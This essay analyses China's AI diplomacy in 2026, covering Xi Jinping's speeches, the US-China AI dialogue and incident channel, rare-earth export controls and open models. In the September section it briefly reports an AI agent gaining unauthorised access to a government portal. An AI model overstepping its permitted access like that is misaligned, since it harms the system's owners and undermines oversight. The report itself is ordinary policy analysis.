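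Party leaders may also see the two dangers as less distinct than Western researchers do. Sheehan and Singer write that Beijing fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A leadership that wants the final say over important technology would lose it if Washington could cut off the chips or if the AI system could no longer be controlled.

Reducing the risk of losing control could conflict with reducing the risk of foreign domination. Developers can reduce the first risk by testing longer and delaying their most capable models, but doing so could leave China more dependent on countries that went faster. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 avoids choosing between the two, calling the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of risks the "starting point and goal" (出发点和落脚点). Sheehan and Singer judge that in practice Beijing still gives more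 weight to development. Fear of foreign domination is one possible reason, but the government also wants AI to help with a weak economy and an ageing population, and would want this even without a rival.

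## What Xi Jinping said about AI to different audiences in 2026

Xi Jinping outranks every committee that writes China's AI guidance, and in 2026 he spoke about AI to three foreign audiences. He met President Trump three times between May and November, gave a keynote at a conference in Shanghai in July, and addressed Asia-Pacific business leaders and governments in November. In Shanghai and at two of the meetings with Trump, he called for human control of AI, but he presented AI to the Asia-Pacific audience mainly as a source of growth. Before all three audiences, he objected to countries shutting each other out, most sharply in Shanghai.

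### The Shanghai keynote

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the agreement founding WAICO was signed. He made four recommendations to an international audience and mentioned the Global South twice.

He began by calling AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and wanted countries to encourage open-source development and use AI to modernise old industries and build new ones. Open-source development suits China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models, as well as countries that cannot afford to build their own.

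Xi then asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always be "under human control". In the next sentence he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He supports precautions against AI itself and rejects restrictions on other countries, but he offered no way to tell them apart. American officials say they restrict chips because of what an army could do with them, which is also a claim about the dangers of AI. Xi's objection to countries putting their own security first would apply to almost every government, including China's.

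On culture, Xi warned that AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations, and said that "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值) should shape the technology. That phrase is the party's alternative to the "universal values" that Western governments invoke. His warning resembles the charge of cultural hegemony in the 2023 report on the United States, but he accused nobody. The concern about diversity is reasonable, because a chatbot trained mostly on English text may handle a small country's language and history badly. The Ugandan chatbot that repeated Beijing's accounts of China showed that Chinese models can cause the same problem.

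Xi's last recommendation was for a global governance framework based on consensus, with help for the Global South and no "new historical injustice" in AI (新的历史不公). He did not explain what the old injustice was. Earlier in the speech he had listed the steam engine, electricity and the internet as technologies that changed the world, so he probably meant that industrialisation enriched a few countries, which then dominated the rest. This was his strongest description of an outcome to prevent, but it could happen without a hegemon, because a country without reliable electricity or trained engineers could fall permanently behind even if nobody tried to hold it back.

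Xi also asked countries to recognise the "important role" of the UN. A year earlier, China's Action Plan had called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. A change of phrase in one speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the vaguer wording suited Xi as host, since he had just helped to found an organisation outside the UN.

The line about AI not being one country's "solo performance" came after the four recommendations, when Xi introduced WAICO. In context, it promoted the new organisation as much as it criticised Washington. Neither the Chinese text nor the official English translation contains the word "hegemony".

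Xi returned to loss of control in his closing remarks. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控). The official English translation, "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", weakens the link between AI's speed and the urgency of those measures. Xi did not suggest slowing down. In 2023, China's UN ambassador had compared AI to a wild horse that might run away. Xi called it a "fine steed" and said China would make sure that it galloped "with both speed and stability".

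### What China pledged

Xi's new promises were about access to AI. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather warning system.

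The number of training places is modest. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, each would get about 37, or seven or eight a year. That could still help a small ministry with no AI specialists. MAZU may be the most useful of the three, because storm warnings also help people who will never use a chatbot.

None of the pledges was specifically about loss of control. Xi did not offer to pay for safety research, let foreigners test Chinese models or accept a limit on Chinese developers. If spending reflects priorities, the keynote is better evidence that China wants to spread AI than that it wants to restrain it. But training places are also much easier to promise than a method for controlling very capable AI, because nobody has such a method yet.

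### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

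Assessments of the meeting differed. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialist comments, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that by September the two sides had signed nothing on AI and the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving.

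### Washington in September

In the weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, AI risk had become a subject of public dispute in the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation and cooperation with China, but argued that China must not become the dominant AI power.

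Trump dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to benefit the United States. Amodei also calls for keeping China behind in AI, which makes it easier for Chinese commentators to treat the danger he describes as an excuse for what they call technological hegemony.

Xi did not repeat that accusation when he met Trump on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries may compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and said people must keep it under their control.

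The request not to "guard against each other" was a polite version of the complaint about export controls. It also applied to China, whose regulators had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip over alleged security risks.

Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports Trump as saying that AI "bears on the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. This sounds more concerned than Trump did in public. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's appeal for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xinhua's account is not a transcript, and the agency had reason to present Trump as agreeing with Xi.

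### Two versions of the September agreement

Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September, uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence" or "SI", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI".

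*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. But according to *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, which is not the same as agreeing to use the term. The term can mislead readers because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" sounds like a discussion of the danger from such AI, but under Trump's definition it could be about any AI system.

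The channel could be useful if an AI system does something its makers did not intend. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might think it was an attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, provided that Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

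CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. How useful such talks are depends largely on who attends. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the two teams were badly matched at AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

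### Shenzhen in November

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington released its new chip rules. Xinhua's account, which Xiong (2026) republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has one sentence on AI from each leader. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". This time Xinhua used Trump's own term, "super intelligence", when reporting his remarks, and still used "AI" for Xi's.

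The American account was more specific. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

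The broad version would rule out weapons such as the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars by itself, because a machine makes the military decision. The narrow version would permit them, because nobody would call such an attack a major operation. Even the narrow version would go further than the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

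BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Reuters paraphrases Bessent as referring to "other safeguards", which gives this some support. But BigGo Finance's summary needs confirmation, because it also says the leaders agreed to extend the trade truce, while Reuters expected them to decide the truce's future in December. BigGo Finance also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition.

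The two governments' accounts compare as follows:

| Subject | Chinese account | American account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: regular talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next session *in* November | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next session *by* November | Both |
| September: incident channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" | Both |
| September: what to call AI | Keeps "AI" | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | US only |
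| September: human control of AI | Xi called for it | Not in the announcement of the dialogue and channel | China only |
| November: human control of AI in general | Xi called for it | Bessent spoke only of military uses | China only |
| November: humans in military decisions | Not mentioned | Agreed, according to Bessent | US only |
| November: "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned | Bessent referred to "other safeguards" | News summary; partial US support |

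Beijing may have left out the military understanding because it did not want to publicise a limit on its own armed forces, or because it thought Bessent was presenting a general exchange of views as a firm agreement. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, because China already says publicly that people must always control AI weapons and would have had little reason to avoid repeating this. If so, the understanding is weaker than Bessent suggested. Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of his interview mentions the session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

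### Growth at APEC

In the same two days, Xi addressed both the business and government meetings of APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies that deals mainly with trade. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) told executives on 18 November that many large AI models had emerged among APEC members. He wanted these economies to cooperate more closely on AI and turn their strengths in innovation into "drivers of growth". He described China, where his listeners might invest or sell, as a huge testing ground for robots, self-driving cars and drone deliveries.

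The next day he told the leaders that the digital economy and AI were "engines of innovation-driven growth". He calls for better digital infrastructure, secure flows of data across borders and the "broad application" of AI in Xi (2026), *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*.

Xi still complained about exclusion, using the language of trade policy. He told the executives that protectionism was "rampant", and told the leaders that cooperation should be open "rather than exclusive or fragmented". He also asked for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment", which closely matches one of WAICO's founding aims.

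In his remarks on trade and innovation at the APEC meeting, Xi kept to general principles, although many of the governments there had a stake in the dispute. Four of the five countries newly covered by the American chip rules (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) belong to APEC, as do five of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, including the United States. Xi was chairing a meeting that works by consensus, and an open quarrel with Washington could have spoiled it.

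### Why the emphasis changed

The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | Shanghai | Meetings with Trump | APEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message about AI | A source of growth that people must control | A shared risk that people must control | A source of growth |
| Complaint about restrictions | Others "overstretch" national security | Do not "guard against each other" | Keep cooperation open and "nondiscriminatory" |
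| Remedy | A global framework, WAICO and aid | Talks between the two governments | Open trade and wide use of AI |

The simplest explanation for most of these differences is that Xi chose from a fixed set of messages according to who was listening. On 19 November, he described AI to the APEC leaders as an engine of growth and told Trump that it must always remain under human control. His priorities are unlikely to have changed between two meetings on the same day, and he had already put both ideas in one speech in Shanghai.

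Xi was also bargaining with Trump, which gave him another reason to be polite. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during the trade consultations shortly before the September visit. Berkowitz adds that Bessent, the American treasury secretary, used those meetings to press for the incident channel. The governments were negotiating tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Xi wanted assurances on Taiwan. Accusing Trump of hegemony would have put both at risk.

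Xi gave the Shanghai keynote between Trump's visit to Beijing and his own visit to Washington, so he may have softened that speech for the same reason. But China had already avoided naming the United States in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, when no such deal was pending, so bargaining probably strengthened an existing habit.

The summer's incidents and the public argument over AI risk made it easier for Trump to accept a channel he might otherwise have considered unnecessary. They explain less about Beijing's position, since Xi had called for human control before most of this happened. His vice-president, Han Zheng, used the same stock phrase about developing AI "for the positive and for good" at the UN that September.

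There is some evidence that Beijing's concern about control has grown over a longer period. The 2023 demand for human control became a vague reference to "controllability" in the 2025 Action Plan. A year later Xi restored the demand, explicitly warned about loss of control and raised the subject with Trump twice. In September, TC260 also discussed self-improving AI in version 3.0 of its safety framework.

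Xi has also been fairly consistent at home and abroad in calling for AI to be kept under control. The precautions he recommended in Shanghai were nearly the same as those he had given the Politburo in April 2025, so he probably meant them as more than a diplomatic courtesy. He has not yet had to give up much for them, however, because neither the Shanghai pledges nor the published results of his talks with Trump require China to delay or withhold a model.

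### Can two powers speak for everyone?

Guo called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers". Less than three weeks later, on 5 June, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to the major countries. In Xinhua's version of the September talks, Xi describes China and the United States as "both major countries in AI". The foreign ministry's English version says that both have "strong AI capabilities", which avoids awkwardly repeating Mao's term.

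These statements are compatible if the two governments discuss only the dangers they are best placed to reduce. Their companies build most of the world's strongest models, and a war between the two countries would harm everyone. An incident channel gives neither country more control over AI, and other governments would benefit if it prevented a conflict. Xi made a similar argument in Washington. The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026) reports that he spoke there of the two largest economies' shared responsibility for human development. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China described the dialogue that way on 28 September.

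But the talks also give China a privileged position that it says no country should have. WAICO's other members do not take part and learn the results from two governments that describe them differently. If the two powers agreed on minimum rules for AI, other countries would face strong pressure to accept them, whatever the UN decided. Beijing once objected to this kind of arrangement. In his 1974 speech at the UN, Deng Xiaoping treated deals between the American and Soviet superpowers as collusion between rivals for hegemony.

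The conflict would become serious if the talks moved from preventing accidents to deciding who gets access to AI models and chips. Brookings lists open-source models, chip export controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle. Washington might ask Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing their most capable models, and offer better access to chips in return. Such a deal could reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control and remove one of China's main grievances. But many developing countries would lose the part of Chinese AI they find most useful, without having a say in the deal.

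The published results do not go that far. Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

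## China's own drive to lead in AI

In 2017, China set out to lead the world in AI, four years before its diplomats submitted their first paper against using military AI to pursue hegemony. Its domestic plans instruct officials and companies, so they are better evidence of its ambitions than a speech to foreign guests. Beijing responds to the charge of hypocrisy by saying that leading differs from dominating. China already dominates rare-earth metals, and how it uses that position is the best available test of Beijing's response.

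### What the plans aim for

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for AI in three stages in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020. The council also admitted weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Its aim of closing these gaps predated Washington's first broad chip controls by five years, so China's search for self-reliance did not begin as a response to them.

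The controls did make it more urgent. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to "persist in being self-reliant" and to focus on mastering advanced chips and basic software. He also called AI a potential "international public good" and wanted China to help the Global South develop its own capabilities. So he gave party leaders the same message about sharing that he gives foreigners, along with a more competitive one.

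In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, finds it more focused on security than the 2021 plan, which predates the main American controls. Its tone is also more confident. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

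The wording of the three documents compares as follows. All the quotations from the Five-Year Plan except the last come from EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a project on Chinese legal reform. The last is a literal translation of the Chinese.

| | 2017 AI plan | April 2025 Politburo session | 2026 Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "win superiority in the field of AI" | "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" |
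| Self-reliance | Stronger "original innovation capability" | An "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software | An "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software |
| "Commanding heights" | "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" | Phrase absent from Xinhua's summary | "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" |

"Commanding heights" (制高点) is a military term for high ground from which an army controls the land around it. Translators often lose the metaphor. EUCLERA uses "seize strategic advantages" in AI applications, and the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), on which the plan is based, uses "gain the edge". A translator at Georgetown University's CSET complains that the official English "glosses over much of the nuance" of the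 Chinese, in a note to his own version of the CCP Central Committee's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

Translators can also make a text sound more aggressive. EUCLERA writes that China seeks a "dominant position" in technology in general, where the official English version has "leading position". A reader who saw only EUCLERA's wording might think Beijing had admitted to wanting hegemony. Chinese officials use the high-ground metaphor for many industries, so it is evidence of little more than a strong wish to be ahead.

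The Five-Year Plan, which far outranks a foreign ministry paper, also opposes hegemony. Its first chapter warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats". In chapter 24, on foreign policy, the plan firmly opposes 霸权霸道霸凌 (hegemonic, domineering and bullying) behaviour, the same three words used in the title of the 2023 report on the United States. The plan does not connect either passage to AI. But the same chapter promises "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) for international rules on AI, so China wants to lead in setting the rules as well as in the technology.

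Washington is at least as ambitious. Chorzempa points out that its AI Action Plan seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase Chinese drafters would avoid. China's plans therefore show that it wants to be first, but not how it would treat countries that came to depend on it.

### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in powerful magnets and other components. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The Five-Year Plan calls for China to keep strengthening its "competitive advantages in rare earths".

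On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths, battery materials and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds. The most far-reaching measure, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, would require companies in other countries to get Chinese permission to sell certain goods to one another. The law firm CMS says in *China tightens export controls on rare earths* that this was the first time China had formally applied its export controls beyond its borders.

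The ministry claimed authority over foreign-made goods in two ways, the first based on what they contained. A listed product made abroad needed a permit if Chinese rare earths on the ministry's list accounted for at least 0.1 percent of its value. For example, a Japanese company would have needed a permit from Beijing to sell a German customer a $200 motor component whose magnets contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, exactly 0.1 percent of the component's value.

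The second depended on how companies made the goods. Listed products needed a permit if a factory abroad had made them with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. The ministry also required sellers to give each buyer a declaration that the goods were subject to Chinese controls, so the obligation would have passed from one company to the next with each sale of a magnet.

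Chipmakers depend on these products in several ways. Their machines contain precise motors with strong magnets, and they coat silicon wafers with thin layers of metal from blocks called sputtering targets, some of which contain rare earths. The ministry promised to review applications case by case if the goods were for:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers;
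- the equipment and materials for making or testing such chips;
- research on AI "with potential military uses".

The ministry would refuse foreign military users "in principle", along with any use that might improve a country's "potential military capabilities". It did not explain how this last category differed from AI with potential military uses, which it would only review. Almost any capable AI model has some military use, so officials could have approved or refused nearly any application from an AI developer. American officials also struggle to separate military from civilian computing.

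### How they compare with the American controls

Beijing condemns Washington for applying US law to trade between other countries, but China's October notice did the same with Chinese law. Its main provisions closely resemble those of the US rules.

| | China's October 2025 notice | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made abroad: contents | Listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1 percent or more | Controlled American content above 25 percent in most cases; lower limits for some goods and destinations |
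| Goods made abroad: technology | Made with Chinese rare-earth technology | Made with American software or equipment |
| Advanced chipmaking | Case-by-case review at 14 nanometres or smaller, or 256 or more memory layers | Since 2022, limits on supplying Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres or smaller, or 128 or more memory layers |
| Companies owned by a restricted company | Covered at 50 percent ownership | Covered at 50 percent under a September 2025 rule that Washington suspended that November |
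| Destinations | Every country outside mainland China | Mainly China and other countries Washington distrusts |
| Foreign-made goods in practice | Suspended before the rules took effect | Enforced for years |

Washington controls most advanced chips by how they are made, regardless of their share of American content. The gap between 0.1 and 25 percent, which makes the Chinese rule look far stricter, is therefore misleading.

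A better criticism is that the rules covered a wide range of products. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found that China's legal terms resembled the American ones but covered many commercial goods "without reference to their national security applications". A magnet in a washing machine could need the same permit as one in a missile. The ministry would have considered the magnet's use before deciding on a permit, but the washing-machine company would still have had to apply. Only humanitarian uses such as disaster relief were exempt, and exporters still had to notify the ministry by email within ten working days.

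China's notice applied to every country, which China could argue made it fairer in one respect. But China had already singled out the United States in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to that country alone, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In October 2025, Beijing also put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, which it uses to restrict their business with China, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025).

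The ministry defended its new export rules much as American officials defend theirs. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* reports that the ministry said foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, and that the new rules would stop them getting round existing limits. CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the scope "limited" and promised to make licensing easier. Jake Sullivan had likewise called the American chip controls narrow, but Beijing did not accept that as an excuse.

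### What Beijing suspended and what it kept

The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. Before then, Beijing suspended the October package for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to expire, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026) while it negotiated a broader trade deal. Foreign companies therefore never had to comply with the most intrusive part of the notice.

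But Beijing kept its earlier controls. Since April 2025 exporters in China have needed licences for seven rare earths, which Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The October notice had extended controls to foreign products containing the same seven elements. The Japanese company in the example no longer needs China's permission to sell its component to Germany, but its supplier still needs permission to send it the dysprosium.

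Beijing also suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 24 November 2026 it extended that suspension until 27 January 2027, but kept a ban on supplying American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls days earlier. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, so the extension is some evidence of restraint. But a government that wanted to keep the threat available for the next round of talks would also have extended it.

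### Open models as promise and practice

China also answers the charge of seeking dominance by saying that it gives its AI away. It called for open-source AI in the 2023 Initiative, and Xi repeated the call in Shanghai in July 2026.

Chinese companies follow this approach unevenly. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which Bloomberg described as Alibaba's new flagship, without releasing the weights. Customers of Qwen4-Max depend on Alibaba for continued access, as customers of a closed American model depend on its maker.

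These were company decisions, and neither shows what the state wants. Alibaba can charge for access to a closed model, while Moonshot, a much smaller company, can use an open release to attract developers. The Five-Year Plan requires neither choice. It includes a goal to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem", and the government's annual work report in March promised to support open-source AI communities, but Chorzempa notes that the plan leaves laboratories such as Alibaba free to become more closed.

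The Chinese government takes diplomatic credit for openness that it encourages but does not guarantee. A ministry in Ethiopia can keep a Chinese model it has downloaded, but the next version may not be open. A country that needs the newest models could then become dependent again.

Openness also had a national purpose from the start. The State Council's 2017 plan, under the heading "Open-Source and Open", called for companies, universities and researchers to share their work, and for "two-way conversion and application" of civilian and military technology. This meant cooperation within China at least as much as sharing with the world. The Five-Year Plan has a more international aim, and lists "globally open-source technology systems" next to the World AI Cooperation Organization. The US government also sees political benefits in openness, and its AI Action Plan refers to the "geostrategic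 value" of open models. A country that publishes its models to spread its technology may still benefit those who adopt it.

### Does Beijing oppose only other countries' dominance?

Critics can make a strong case that China's drive to lead in AI contradicts its warnings about AI hegemony. China wants the commanding heights of AI while warning against any one country holding them. It calls American export controls hegemonic, yet it wrote similar ones within three years of the first broad American chip rule. It also plans to strengthen its advantage in rare earths, where it already has the kind of control it fears others will gain in AI.

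China's reply begins with its pledge never to seek hegemony, which rules out coercing others but not leading in AI. Chinese experts also present the country's export controls as defensive. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Global Times that the controls protect national security and help prevent greater international instability.

The timing of China's export controls supports part of this argument. China restricted gallium and germanium in 2023, after the first American chip rules, and announced its October 2025 controls ten days after the American rule on companies' subsidiaries. It has also suspended its harshest measures when Washington eased the pressure. If China had only wanted to exploit its monopoly, it could have acted much earlier.

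Even if China's controls are meant defensively, they can hurt countries that did nothing to provoke them. Beijing introduced the April 2025 licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and required them for exports to every country. Within weeks, some European makers of car parts had to stop production for lack of magnets, although their governments had not imposed the tariffs. Chinese diplomats similarly complain that American chip rules damage businesses in third countries for the sake of a quarrel between two powers.

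If China may control magnets because a foreign army might use them, the United States may control chips for the same reason. Beijing could still argue that the American controls are too broad or last too long, and the past four years would give it a reasonable case. But it would have to give up the claim that such controls are wrong in themselves. It came close to doing so in its 2025 Action Plan, when it asked for the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technology.

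The charge of double standards is therefore mostly right about export controls, where China has done what it condemns, though on a smaller scale and with longer pauses. The charge is weaker on AI itself, because China doesn't yet have a lead it could abuse and its companies have made many of their models easier to obtain than the best American ones.

### Conduct that would tell leading from dominating

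The most useful evidence would be the conditions China attaches to supply. Requiring buyers to keep magnets out of missiles is an ordinary security measure, but making a licence depend on a country's position on Taiwan, or on its buying Huawei equipment, would be coercion by China's own definition. In a worrying precedent from 2010, Japanese importers reported that Chinese rare-earth shipments had stopped after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Beijing denied imposing an embargo.

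Another sign would be China accepting an outside ruling against itself, as it did after the United States, the European Union and Japan won a World Trade Organization case against its limits on rare-earth exports in 2014. Beijing abolished its export quotas the following year. It could show the same restraint in AI by giving WAICO's members a binding promise of continued supply, with an independent body to hear complaints. The founding agreement, as Magliveras describes it, includes neither the promise nor the body.

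For AI models, Beijing's principles would be tested most clearly if a Chinese company developed the world's strongest model. Beijing could let the company publish or sell it on equal terms, or it could reserve access for friendly governments. Its principles would allow some limits, such as restricting a model that testing showed could help terrorists make a pathogen, but they would not allow refusing access to a country because it had joined Pax Silica.

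An earlier test will come on 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the October controls expires. If talks with the United States fail, China could exempt countries outside the dispute. If it restores the notice as written, companies in Japan, Germany and Brazil will need China's permission to trade with one another.

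## How Western accounts of the worst outcome differ

American strategy aims to prevent China from becoming the world leader in AI, a goal Beijing set for itself in 2017. Other Western writers worry more about a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, a coup inside a democracy, or AI that nobody can stop. Several of them criticise Washington as well as Beijing, and agree with Beijing on some points.

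### Washington's fear of losing the race

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own plan in Shanghai. The White House's official page for *America's AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the page, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" (its companies, chips, models and customers) will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Asia Times, which quotes these opening lines, interprets the plan as envisioning a world controlled by American technology. *AI Action Plan*, a shorter White House web summary, refers to "security" benefits instead of "military" ones.

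In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), officials predict an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and call this opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". In the section on diplomacy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, they say they want to sell American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". They warn that America could lose these countries too, because if it fails to meet their demand, they will turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. Beijing makes the same complaint about dependence on America.

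The administration also treats control of scarce technology as an asset. It says America and its close allies hold "near-monopolies" on many components needed to make chips, and it wants new controls on the parts inside chipmaking machines. It wants allies to adopt these controls and not sell China what America withholds. If they do sell it, the administration proposes using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs" against them. This passage supports the Chinese charge of hegemony better than any other in the plan, because the administration is proposing to coerce friendly countries to keep a technology scarce.

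Officials do discuss dangers from AI itself. They admit that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", want research on how to control those systems, and call for tests of whether models could help someone build weapons. But the reason they give for the control research is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, and they don't present loss of control as a possible catastrophe.

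When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology" (White House, 2025). The National Security Strategy of December 2025 still calls for American technology and standards in AI to "drive the world forward". But in it the administration also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for America and says it must prevent domination by others. It therefore distinguishes dominance in a technology from domination of other countries, much as Beijing distinguishes leading from hegemony. Neither government explains how it would keep the first from turning into the second.

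### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the fullest argument that democracies must stay ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means AI systems that match Nobel prizewinners in many fields and can work on their own.

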